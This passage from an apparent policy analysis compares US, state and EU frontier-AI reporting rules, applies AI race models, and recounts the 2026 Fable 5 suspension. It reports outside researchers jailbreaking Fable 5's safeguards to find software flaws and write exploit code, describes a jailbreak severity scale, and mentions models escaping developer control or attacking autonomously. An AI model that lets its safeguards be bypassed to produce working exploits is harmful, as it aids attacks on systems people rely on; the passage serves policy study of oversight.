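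The Chinese rules, however, were designed mainly to control what chatbots tell the public, and the 2023 measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Unlike the 2023 order, the rules don't require companies to report test results on biological weapons or self-replication. Dean Ball was surprised that Beijing allowed the open release of a model as powerful as Kimi K3, and attributed the decision mostly to the Communist Party's failure to see serious dangers in AI, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

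The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by people at Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

An American reporting mandate would therefore require some information that China doesn't, but American companies would not be racing against unregulated ones. The difference would cost about $67,000 a year, which is too little to affect who wins.

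### Why a small lead makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports part of what each camp believes about the race argument. It models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take effort away from the race, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

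A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The other team can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and it then expects a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It has no reason to gamble as long as:

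s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The size of the leader's lead therefore limits how safe it can be. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to that team and letting the leader win only 0.3, so it would race. These numbers are illustrative and aren't a forecast of the danger from any real AI.

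This result gives some support to the case for faster development. If a regulation that applied only to the leader cut its advantage by a third, the level of safety it could maintain would also fall by a third, from 0.4 to about 0.27. But a review that finds flaws and gets them fixed uses the lead to improve safety, which is the best use of a lead. Time that a finished model spends waiting for an official to open the file is lost. A report that causes no delay does not reduce the lead.

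By the same logic, treating speed as the only goal is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

### When knowing about rivals makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when the teams know more, which is a problem for advocates of disclosure. The table applies their formulas to two teams in two situations.

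| Situation | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (e = 1), capabilities spread from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals (e = 0.5), capabilities spread from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first situation, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners on safety. When capabilities are secret, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will both cut corners if they see they are close. In the second situation, cutting corners matters more than capability, so every team is weak enough to take large risks when it can't see its rival's capability. Making capabilities public then helps, because a team that sees it has a clear lead can be more careful.

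Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck, so that the higher score doesn't always win. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. A team ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, while secrecy still leaves weak teams taking risks.

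The paper illustrates both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which led President Eisenhower to speed up the American program. These cases show how the model works but are weak evidence for it, since other explanations fit them too.

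Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisiveness tends to be high when progress is quick and predictable. AI fits that description better in 2026 than it did in 2023, when they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, so there is more reason now to be careful about publishing capabilities. But these race models assume one prize for whoever finishes first, and so far every leading AI model has had competitors within months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

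### Which reports carry this danger

In these race models, the danger comes from rivals learning how capable each other's AI is. A confidential report to an American agency doesn't give competitors this information unless it leaks. Publishing the abilities of a released model adds little, because competitors can buy access and test it themselves. The risk comes from publishing capability figures for unreleased models. Companies could instead give the sensitive figures to regulators in confidence, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

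Publishing safety measures is less risky than publishing capabilities, but it can still reveal something about capabilities. When teams in the model know only their own capability, the stronger ones choose more safety, so a rival could infer a team's capability from its published safety level. This inference is harder with real companies because their precautions also depend on their staff, lawyers and reputation.

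*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind tended more strongly toward the unsafe option, and participants also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that news of a competitor's progress could lead a trailing company to take more risks, while reliable news of the competitor's precautions might encourage it to adopt similar ones. Volunteers in a simplified game face none of the legal or commercial pressures on a real developer, so the experiment shows only that these effects are plausible.

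A government that hopes to reach an agreement with its rivals to slow down may want them to know more. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that being able to verify each other's research calms a race during development but makes it unstable near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to finish may deploy its own system early. In his model the size of the possible catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because a country suffers equally whether it or its rival causes the disaster, so waiting doesn't protect it. Tan would reduce the danger by making developers liable for harm and by sharing the winner's gains. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries that have not yet started racing can cooperate stably if they fear the disaster more than they want to be first.

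Verification can also expose a government's own weaknesses. According to earlier research cited in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), governments rarely sign arms control agreements because checking a rival's compliance requires this kind of openness. Confidential reports avoid that exposure, but they can't reassure Beijing about what American companies are doing. Officials who held the reports could still share a few facts, such as how developers stop models from escaping a test environment, without revealing how capable the models are.

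## What information the United States government gave up, and what replaces it

The Commerce rule would have given one federal office four kinds of information: planned training runs, large computing clusters, the protection of model weights, and red-team results with any fixes. No single body receives all of that today. State officials and the European Commission each receive some of it, developers publish some on their websites, and some is not disclosed to anyone.

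Most of the replacement information comes from three state laws. California's is SB 53, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European Union's AI Act, its code of practice and CAISI's voluntary agreements fill some of the remaining gaps.

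| Information | Who receives it now | Under what duty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | The European Commission, for models headed for the European market | EU AI Act | A list of covered models, but not the notices |
| Computing clusters | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Protection of model weights | Readers of a developer's safety framework, and the Commission's AI Office | SB 53 now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028, and the EU code for its signatories | A general description, with redactions |
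| Red-team results and fixes for released models | Readers of system cards, and the AI Office. CAISI tests some models itself | The same laws and code, and CAISI's voluntary agreements | Summaries |
| Risk assessments of internal models | California's Office of Emergency Services, with New York and Illinois to follow | SB 53 and its two counterparts | Nothing |
| Accidents | State officials, and the AI Office | Incident rules in the same laws and code | Yearly anonymized state summaries |

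### Training plans and computing clusters

None of the three state laws requires a developer to announce a training run. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model above 10^26 operations, but does not require it to file anything when training begins.

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will at least know who the largest developers are. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before will have to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and both states will publish lists of the companies that file. A company must also file again when it transfers ownership of a model, which partly replaces the Commerce rule's question about who owns the weights. But a company doesn't have to disclose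 in the statement what it is training, and a publicly traded developer has to name only owners with a stake of 50% or more.

Nothing replaces the reporting on computing clusters. A large data center is hard to hide, but an observer can't tell from its size how fast its chips are or which developer is renting them.

### Model weights

SB 53 requires large developers (those above the same $500 million threshold) to describe in a published safety framework how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Because the framework is public, a careful company will keep the description general. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must explain the kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state.

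New York copied most of this, except that it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks how the company "approaches" it. Whether that produces longer answers will depend on enforcement, which can't begin before 2027.

### Test results

The public now gets more information about released models than it would have under the Commerce rule. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

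SB 53 covers narrower subject matter than the 2023 order did. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or escaping the control of its developer or user.

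If tests showed that a model made a skilled criminal much better at shutting down hospital networks, SB 53 wouldn't clearly require the developer to publish the results, because the criminal would be directing the attack. The 2023 order covered the discovery and exploitation of software flaws whether a person or a model was in charge. It isn't clear how SB 53 would apply to the 2025 campaign that used Claude Code, in which people made only four to six key decisions. Developers may publish such test results anyway, as OpenAI does when it rates its models' cybersecurity risk.

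New York copied California's requirement for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal models. A developer can change the schedule in California by notifying the state, but New York's office has to agree to a change.

### How the rules compare

| | Who is covered | When it applies | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
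| RAISE Act | The same | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois law | The same | From January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a security breach, ten for a death | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
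| CAISI's agreements | Companies that choose to sign | First signed in August 2024 | None | None |

The state laws resemble each other by design. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Lawmakers say these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

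In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident.

All three laws have a gap in how they define an incident, which mostly requires that somebody has already been hurt. The New York and Illinois laws also have a gap in their penalties. A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents, but neither state could fine it under the penalty clauses for failing to do so, because those clauses apply only to large frontier developers.

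New York has the best chance of fixing such problems without a new law. It gave the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the Act, the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. It could eventually ask many of the Commerce rule's questions, although nothing requires it to.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits has "no analog" in the other two state laws. The engrossed bill, a version from before the final vote, helps to explain why lawyers disagree about whether officials will see the full audit. It requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy, and lets them ask for access to the report subject to the same redactions. But it also exempts any unredacted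 copy "in the possession of" officials from public records requests, which suggests they might have one. The auditor sees everything, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

#### What Washington can get from the states

California and Illinois may share incident reports with the federal government but do not have to. Their sharing provisions do not mention the regular summaries of risks from internal models. New York's provision lets its office share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. A federal official who wanted to know what several developers had found in their unreleased models would therefore do best to ask New York, which could refuse.

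The states planned for a federal system. Under SB 53, California can recognize a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. New York allows the same but asks for copies of the reports. Illinois would also expect the federal rule to require equivalent audits. These clauses would spare companies from reporting the same incident under several sets of rules. The federal government ended its own reporting duty, which left the states with less to recognize.

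### What Europe receives

The EU's AI Act entitles European officials to earlier notice of some American training runs than any American law does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they will often know before a run is finished that it will reach that level.

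Companies can sign the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined but still has to obey the Act. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model, and publish summaries when needed to address the risks. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt, whereas SB 53 covers such theft only if it leads to death or injury.

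For the United States, companies' reports to the European Commission are a poor substitute. The Commission collects the information to protect Europeans and has no duty to share it with the US government. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American developer keeps for its own research.

### What CAISI learns by agreement

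OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. With this access, government testers can find flaws that the company missed and so would not have reported. In 2025, for example, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control that computer remotely. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

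The agreements are better than the Commerce rule in one respect, because they provide for testing by officials and the rule did not. But they depend on each company's consent, and a company that declines or withdraws faces no penalty. They also cover existing models, so they don't give officials information about what a company will train next year or where. The June 2026 order extended the voluntary approach through a framework that the administration has not published.

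### The case that little was lost

The government had collected only one survey when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The Commerce rule was still a proposal, and virtually every model in use in 2024 fell below its reporting threshold. The reports would have been confidential, so the public lost nothing it could have read. Under SB 53, the public now gets summaries that the rule would have kept confidential.

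The point about the threshold was stronger in 2024, because several models have since passed that threshold and analysts expect many more to do so. The reporting duty therefore ended shortly before it would have applied to many models.

The lack of a final rule matters less than it seems, because the 2023 order had already directed the Commerce Department to collect this information, and the department could have sent another survey in 2025 while it finished the rule. The reports were confidential, so the public probably lost little. But they were meant for officials, and no new law gives federal officials the same material.

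### The case that much was lost

The federal government stopped using its legal power to make companies answer questions, including follow-ups. State laws specify what companies must send but don't set out a similar process for officials to question them. An official who finds a summary too vague may have to open an investigation or hope the next summary is clearer.

The clearest loss is advance notice. Under the Commerce rule, a developer planning to start training on September 1, 2025 would have had to notify the Bureau by April 15. If training took three months and testing two more, the company would have released the model on February 1, 2026. SB 53 would have required a public report that day, nine and a half months after the federal notice.

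Comparable figures are only a partial argument for the Bureau's rule. The Bureau would have asked every company about the same subjects, which would have worked well for computing power, clusters and security arrangements. Test results would have been harder to compare, because the rule left companies free to choose their tests, as the state laws do. Illinois will require summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make the numbers easier to collect but won't make two different tests measure the same thing.

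Officials also lost practice at judging companies' reports. If the rule had taken effect in time for the April 2025 deadline, companies would have filed seven rounds of notices by December 2026. Fifteen companies would have given the Bureau up to 105 filings to compare. Its staff could have learned which companies gave evasive answers and which made wrong predictions about their own models, provided the Bureau kept competent staff.

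Most of what the country lost was early information for federal officials, especially about training runs and clusters. For test results on released models, the state laws are a reasonable replacement and in some ways an improvement.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. Since 2025, Congress has considered pre-empting state AI laws but has not done so. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

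Trump then tried to discourage the states with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force solely to contest such laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

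On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement in which it argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law.

Legal pressure may lead states to weaken their laws even without a ruling. In May 2026, before a court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's law was not a frontier reporting law, though.

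#### The draft Great American AI Act

The broadest recent proposal in Congress was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft, which Roll Call covered on June 4 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still have applied general laws and regulated models after release. Trahan's office expected the draft to override California's law on training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

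In exchange, the draft offered federal versions of much of what SB 53 requires. Developers would have reported incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and licensed auditors would have examined the largest developers twice a year. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years. The draft's definition of an incident was much wider than California's. It included any theft of weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any failure of a model's safeguards, which might have covered a successful jailbreak.

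The problem with the draft was its timetable, which would have blocked state rules on development a year before the main federal duties began. If Congress had passed it on January 1, 2027, the ban on state laws would have applied immediately, but developers would have had until January 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The whole arrangement would have expired on January 1, 2030, so the main federal duties would have applied for only two of its three years.

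It also would have barred any government from using the information companies gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. This would have made companies more willing to talk, but officials who learned of a danger might have been unable to act on it.

#### The FRONTIER Act and its rewrite

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a more limited form of pre-emption. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law cover these areas, and the summary names all three laws as targets.

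The bill would correct some weaknesses in those laws. Help with a cyber weapon would count as a catastrophic risk even if a person is in control. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control whether or not anyone was injured. The heavier duties depend on spending as well as revenue, so a company that earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would be covered, even though its revenue is below the states' threshold. But the bill omits the draft's clause on failed safeguards, so developers would probably not have to report an ordinary jailbreak.

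On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan changed the pre-emption clause to a federal floor, so the bill would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Obernolte hoped that the House would approve the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by then, it expires and someone will have to introduce it again.

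Industry groups still want one national rule. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it shows very little about the cost of reporting by a few frontier developers. At a debate on December 1, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also warned that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). That is a fair objection to many state laws, but the frontier laws don't apply to most small businesses.

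At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the states' rules. SB 53 was in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were weeks from taking effect. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, it would not restore everything the government gave up. According to Trahan's July summary of the bill, developers would register with a new Commerce Department official and report incidents and catastrophic risks, including those from internal models. The summary mentions no duty to report planned training runs or computing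 clusters.

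## What happened in 2026 when the government needed that information

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners but refused to release it to the public because it feared misuse. Many models could already find software flaws. According to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), Mythos stood out because it could link several flaws into a working attack and carry it out on its own. The partners included companies that run critical infrastructure, and they were meant to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

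Because Trump had revoked the 2023 order, no federal rule required Anthropic to tell officials what Mythos could do. Officials relied on what companies chose to share, and Anthropic shared a lot. The company says it worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies from late April to the end of June.

### Two versions of a voluntary order

Trump planned to sign an order on powerful AI models on May 21. The leaked draft offered the government up to 90 days of access to the strongest models before their public release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that concern about Mythos had helped prompt the order and that technology companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

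Trump called off the signing on the day it was scheduled. Politico reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called before the decision, but Musk and Meta both said the conversations came afterward. The night before, Sacks had reportedly worried that the review, which was voluntary in the draft, could one day become mandatory.

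On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the June 2026 order), with the 90 days cut to 30. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to the IAPP.

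Officials would get better information than the 2023 order had required, because they could test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its own tests. But the new order was much narrower. A model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was only average at hacking would not qualify, and the order did not cover training plans or the protection of model weights. Developers could also refuse to take part. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the law professor J. Benton Heath criticized the new order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

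### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, and anyone could use it.

Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., the company received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

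The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Commerce's letter mentioned none of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

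Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every other model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so an official who heard that someone had bypassed them had reason to worry that the next jailbreak would expose more.

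The government relented in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for what his letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)), and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The Commerce Department had acted because of a weakness in the old safeguards. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

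Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). In his letter, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to keep these commitments (DW). So about 17 months after Trump ended the reporting duty for all frontier developers, his Commerce Department had imposed a version of it on one of them. This version had a far harsher penalty than the Commerce rule, and because the two sides negotiated it in private, other companies had to guess what the department might ask of them.

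### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. About 20 partners got access in late June.

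OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary. Sam Altman told staff it was the best way to get the model to everyone soon, according to The Information. But he wrote in a memo that OpenAI had told the government this was not its preferred long-term approach, and the company wrote in its launch post that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (OpenAI). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer the agency's questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, about two weeks after the preview began (Quartz, 2026).

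The two-week delay was modest, about half of what the June 2026 order allows, but the process was odd. According to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Yet after OpenAI announced the wide release, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. A company that disagreed with such a review would have had trouble appealing, because the government had officially made no decision.

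### Would a reporting duty have prevented the shutdown?

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* makes the clearest claim that the reporting duty Trump dropped might have helped. The article recalls that the duty had covered tests of whether users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. When the dispute over Fable 5 began, officials and companies had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify action. One source familiar with the events told Axios that a standard way of rating jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls.

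Anthropic has since published a draft of such a scale, which allows a rough check of how the Amazon report would have scored. A jailbreak earns points for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. The total determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

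Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the severe flaw in the Log4j software component. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By Anthropic's account, the flaws in the Amazon report were equally easy for other models to find, so the jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0 and the model would have stayed online.

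That account depends on Anthropic's own tests and a scale it drafted after the event. The draft also allows reviewers to raise a score if they think it understates the danger, and an alarmed official could have done so. Still, with a scale, officials that Friday evening would have had to ask what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other models did not. An expert can get a rough answer by running the same requests on other models, and Anthropic claimed to have checked this before the day was over.

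An anonymous source's hunch doesn't show that mandatory reporting would have produced the severity scale. The 2023 order did not ask for one. The official red-teaming guidance Biden wanted might have covered severity, and officials reading reports from several companies every quarter might soon have wanted a common measure, though this is only a plausible guess.

The reports would have come at the wrong time. Under the Commerce rule, Anthropic would have filed a notice by April 15, 2026. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent its questions on May 1, the answers would have arrived by May 31, nine days before the launch, with whatever red-team results existed by then. The next notice was due on July 15, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The notice also would not have included Amazon's discovery, because the rule covered developers' own tests and Amazon was an outside company.

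Officials also had better information than those reports would have given them. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI on testing before release, and it says the US government was among those who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The company had warned publicly that narrow jailbreaks would be found. The Commerce Department would have learned little from more test results that it couldn't have learned from CAISI, its own testing body.

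The case for the old duty is stronger when it comes to what government staff would have known. The Bureau, which issued the order against Fable 5, would also have received the companies' reports. Under the Commerce rule, its staff could have read five rounds of them by June 2026. They would have seen how often models from several developers had been jailbroken and how the developers responded, and they might have known whom to phone before sending the letter.

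Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on critical technology under Biden, thinks this was the real failure. He told Politico that because the administration had been dismissive of the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and he described its methods as "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan is defending the government he worked for, and he overstated the result when he called it "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, within days, and GPT-5.6 followed in July.

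CAISI's budget supports the narrower point. It has $15 million to operate, Axios reports, or about 18% of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs to carry out Trump's action plan. Kevin Frazier, now at the Cato Institute, added that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. But CAISI's lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because it apparently knew enough to judge the safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the Bureau consulted it before June 12.

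Some of the trouble may have had nothing to do with a lack of information. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were in court. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. Kahn writes that the company might have escaped the crisis with a different political strategy. If bad relations drove the decision to impose the controls, more red-team data would not have changed it.

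A duty to report could even have made things worse if the Bureau had kept the same power to pull a model. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing what they know if disclosures can trigger enforcement, and it wants review thresholds that don't depend on what firms volunteer. A mandate would require companies to report known flaws, but they could still choose not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell identified this weakness in duties to disclose without a duty to test.

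Officials would probably not have learned of the jailbreak any sooner under a reporting duty, but they might have had enough practice to judge it calmly. That practice would have been more valuable than earlier notice, though it could also have come from hiring more testers at CAISI.

### The case for improvising

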